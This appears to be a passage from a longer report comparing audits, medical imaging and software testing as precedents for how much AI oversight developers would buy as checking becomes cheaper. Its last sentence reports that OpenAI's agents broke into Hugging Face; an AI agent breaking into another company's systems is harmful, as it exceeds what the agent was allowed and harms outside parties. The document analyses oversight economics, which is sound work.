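*How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (Law and Shen, 2024) cites a study in which drones and counting software cut the time for inventory counts in audits from 681 hours to 19. It also explains that auditors traditionally test a sample of a client's transactions, while AI lets them analyze every transaction. That would be a large increase in checking, but this comparison describes what the tools make possible and doesn't measure how much checking auditors did.

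Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, studied how audit firms' use of AI affected their clients and staff. They used more than 310,000 resumes to count AI specialists at the 36 largest American audit firms from 2010 to 2019, then compared firms that added many specialists with firms that added few. Their main measure of audit quality was restatements, which are later corrections to published accounts. A restatement suggests that the audit missed an error. About 14 percent of the accounts in their sample were restated.

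Audit firms whose AI hiring over three years was one standard deviation higher had a restatement rate 5 percentage points lower, a reduction of more than a third. Their audit fees were 0.9 percent lower after one year and 2.1 percent lower after three. They also had 3.6 percent fewer accounting staff after three years and 7.1 percent fewer after four, with the losses concentrated among junior employees.

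The effect on restatements looks too large to come from AI alone. One standard deviation is about seven additional specialists in a firm of 10,000 people, though a few specialists can affect many audits because audit firms develop their AI tools centrally. Fedyk and colleagues controlled for growth in other technical staff, but a firm that hires AI specialists early may also be improving its audits in other ways.

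Law and Shen reached different conclusions about staff and fees. They studied 648 local audit offices, some of which hired an AI employee between 2011 and 2019. At offices that hired one, the number of auditor jobs rose by 4.3 percent relative to offices that had not yet done so, and clients' fees did not change significantly. Law and Shen also reran the earlier study and found that its staffing result depended on how the analysis controlled for firm size.

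The two studies may partly be measuring different things. If a firm gives a new tool to all its offices at once, comparing offices will miss much of the tool's effect. Law and Shen's interviews suggest that local offices decide whether to use the tools, which supports comparing offices as they did. But Fedyk and colleagues found that local AI hiring mattered little once they accounted for hiring across the whole firm. I wouldn't put much trust in either study's staffing figure.

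The two studies agree more closely on serious errors. Law and Shen found no significant fall in restatements overall, but they found about 35 percent fewer severe restatements, in which a company warns investors not to rely on its earlier accounts. Fedyk and colleagues found that the rate of severe restatements fell by 1.4 percentage points, from a base of about 3 percent.

Clients seem to have received better audits for about the same money. On the average fee of $2.63 million, a 2.1 percent cut saves the client about $55,000. The result fits the quantity condition if auditors examine more transactions, but it doesn't fit the spending condition. It also shows a weakness in the simple model of a binding minimum, because the law fixed the number of audits but auditors could still change how thorough each one was. Partners told Fedyk and colleagues that clients expected them to use AI and charge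 lower fees.

### Medical imaging

In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, which radiologists could read faster. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes the result as a Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total use. Within a year of the switch at Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans. In departments that went digital, the typical wait for an X-ray report on an emergency patient who had been sent home fell from 76 hours to 38. From 2000 to 2008, the use of imaging per insured American rose by 60 percent.

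Some of that growth was probably a response to lower cost, if we count waiting as a cost. Mousa's example is the whole-body CT scan, which doctors once reserved for exceptional injuries and now order routinely because the results come quickly. But American doctors had other reasons to order scans. GAO's *Medicare* (2008), a report by federal auditors on the public insurance program for older Americans, found that by 2006 about two-thirds of the program's spending on physician imaging went to scans in doctors' offices. A doctor with a scanner in the office could earn money from each scan. Medicare's administrators also listed better equipment, patient demand and fear of malpractice suits as possible causes.

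A change in Medicare's fees helps separate the effect of insurance payment from the effect of the cost of reading a scan. In 2007, Medicare capped what it paid doctors for performing many types of scan, and the fees for three common MRI scans fell by 21 to 40 percent.

| Per Medicare patient | 2000 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging tests | 1.41 | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| Spending on imaging | $220 | $419 | $375 |

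The number of tests per patient rose 3.2 percent in 2007, while spending fell 10.5 percent. Tests under the cap rose 7.4 percent per patient, compared with 2.0 percent for other tests. Medicare's administrators had expected the cap to cut payments for the affected services by about 20 percent, so a simple calculation gives an elasticity of about 0.23.

That number isn't a price elasticity of demand, because Medicare paid the lower price, while doctors ordered the scans and received less for each one. Some doctors may have ordered more to protect their incomes, a response that GAO notes some earlier studies had found. The capped tests also included nearly all MRI and CT scans, and use of these may already have been growing faster than use of other tests. Medicare's administrators asked GAO to compare the earlier trends, but GAO declined because its report was about patients' access to scans.

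The underlying growth is also disputed. David Levin and colleagues at Thomas Jefferson University argued that imaging use had leveled off from 2005, before the cut, according to AuntMinnie's *GAO numbers overstate growth in medical imaging*.

England offers a cleaner comparison, because its public hospitals mostly pay doctors salaries. *Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE) and picture archiving and communication* (Collin, Reeves and colleagues, 2008) compared one hospital trust that introduced digital imaging in 2001–2 with three that did not. If faster images greatly increased demand, scans should have risen more in the trust with digital imaging.

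Only some kinds of scan became more common. At the digital trust, the odds that an inpatient had a CT scan fell by 17 percent relative to the other trusts. The odds of a CT scan at an outpatient appointment rose by 89 percent, but from a very low starting level, and one of the trusts without the system had a similar increase. Repeat CT scans within 48 hours became more common, while repeat X-rays at the next outpatient appointment became less common. The overall use of X-rays did not clearly change. The study included only one digital trust, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it gives little support for a general surge in scanning.

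Collin and colleagues also studied a computer system for ordering laboratory tests that showed doctors a patient's earlier results. At outpatient appointments, the odds of ordering a full blood count fell by three quarters relative to the trusts without the system. Doctors may have stopped repeating tests whose results they could now see. AI developers might similarly run fewer evaluations if they could cheaply look up what earlier tests had established.

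The amount of human work depends on which step becomes faster. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* explains that MRI scanners now handle more patients per day, but radiologists still need as long to report on each one. A hospital whose scanner goes from two patients an hour to three needs 50% more reporting time. *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours* (Bruls and Kwee, 2020) found that the workload on nights, weekends and holidays at one Dutch hospital quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. CT scans increased while X-rays declined.

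Counts of scans can also understate the growth in checking, because radiologists may have more images to review in each scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites British figures that show the number of images per CT examination rising by 49 to 75 percent between 2007 and 2010, depending on the part of the body.

The number of scans may also be limited by how much time the doctors ordering them have. *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* found that emergency doctors with more patients were less likely to order most kinds of imaging, after adjusting for differences among the patients. Having radiologists work faster would not fully remove that limit.

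### Software testing

A software test runs part of a program and compares the result with the one the programmer expected. Once someone has written the test, rerunning it costs almost nothing. According to *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (2023), Google's Chrome project ran 276 million test cases on 9,524 code changes in January 2021, or about 29,000 per change.

If people ran Chrome's tests by hand, at five minutes per test and $30 an hour, one day of testing would cost about $22 million. Google would not have bought that much testing at that price, so this is the clearest example of the quantity condition in the three fields. We can't calculate an elasticity from it, because Chrome's programmers also write far more code than a small project's do, and every change triggers another round of tests.

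The effect on spending is harder to establish. *Software Must Move!* (2010) puts integration and testing at half the cost of developing software, but this is a rule of thumb and includes the work of fitting a program's parts together. Even if a company now spends more on running tests, its total testing budget may have fallen because it employs fewer manual testers.

Even when each test is cheap, running all of them can exceed a company's capacity. *An approach for Test Impact Analysis on the Integration Level in Java* (2022) reports that Google ran 150 million tests a day and still did not find it worthwhile to test every code change separately. When tests delay their work, developers switch some off or postpone them until the end of the release cycle. Ericsson, a telecommunications company, needs expensive specialized machines for testing, so its managers weigh the cost of more machines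 against slower results or fewer tests. Both companies decide how much to test, within the limits of their machines and schedules.

In software testing, people's time can cost much more than the machines. *Benchmarking Web-testing* (2016) estimates the costs of a project with about 2.2 million test runs, in which 3.2 percent of runs give a false alarm that costs $9.60 to inspect. Eliminating the false alarms would save $672,027, while switching from the slowest testing tool to the fastest would save only about $8,000. Such a company would gain much more from accurate tests than from cheaper runs, and the same is probably true of a developer whose staff must review alerts from an AI monitor.

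The evidence on release cycles is weak. *Benchmarking Web-testing* cites a 2004 industry report claiming that programmers combine their work infrequently when building and testing the program takes 30 to 40 minutes, but whenever they like when it takes two minutes or less. This suggests that companies use faster tests partly to work in smaller steps. But combining code is an internal step, and a company can do it many times a day while releasing a new version only once a month.

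### How close the parallels are

| | Audit | Medical imaging | Software testing | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The audited company | Mostly insurers or the state | The software company | Mostly the developer |
| Who is harmed by a missed fault? | Investors | The patient | Customers and the company | Users, outsiders and the developer |
| Is an amount required? | One audit a year | Usually not | Usually not | Seldom a specific number |
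| Does a check delay a sale? | Seldom | No, the scan is itself a sale | It can delay a release | It can delay a release |

Audit is the best parallel for a future in which the law requires independent checks of every major model. For now, developers do most of their own checking, and no outside assessor has to approve a model before they can sell it. A company makes a finite number of transactions in a year, so an auditor can eventually examine all of them, but a model can give endlessly many different answers. Demand for AI oversight could therefore keep responding to lower prices for longer than demand for audits. On the other hand, investors can see from a restatement that an earlier audit probably failed, while a developer's customers may never learn that a test missed something.

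American imaging is probably the worst guide to how much oversight a developer would buy. A doctor can order a scan that an insurer pays for and earn a fee from it, while a developer pays for its own evaluations and earns nothing directly from running more. We should therefore expect developers to respond less strongly to cheaper checking than American doctors did. The English evidence is more relevant because most of the fee incentive is absent in England. The response there was small and uneven.

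Software companies are the most similar to AI developers. They pay for their own tests, decide how many to run and lose time when tests delay a release. But a software test usually has a definite right answer, and a programmer can often fix the fault it finds in a few lines of code. An AI evaluation may need a second model to judge the answer and a person to check that judgment. If it finds a serious fault, the developer may have to retrain the model, so an additional check can cost the developer far more than the price of running it.

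The two kinds of failure also harm different people. A crashing browser annoys its users, who can switch to another, so Google has a commercial reason to catch the bug. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the direct victim was another company, so OpenAI had a weaker commercial reason to prevent the break-in.
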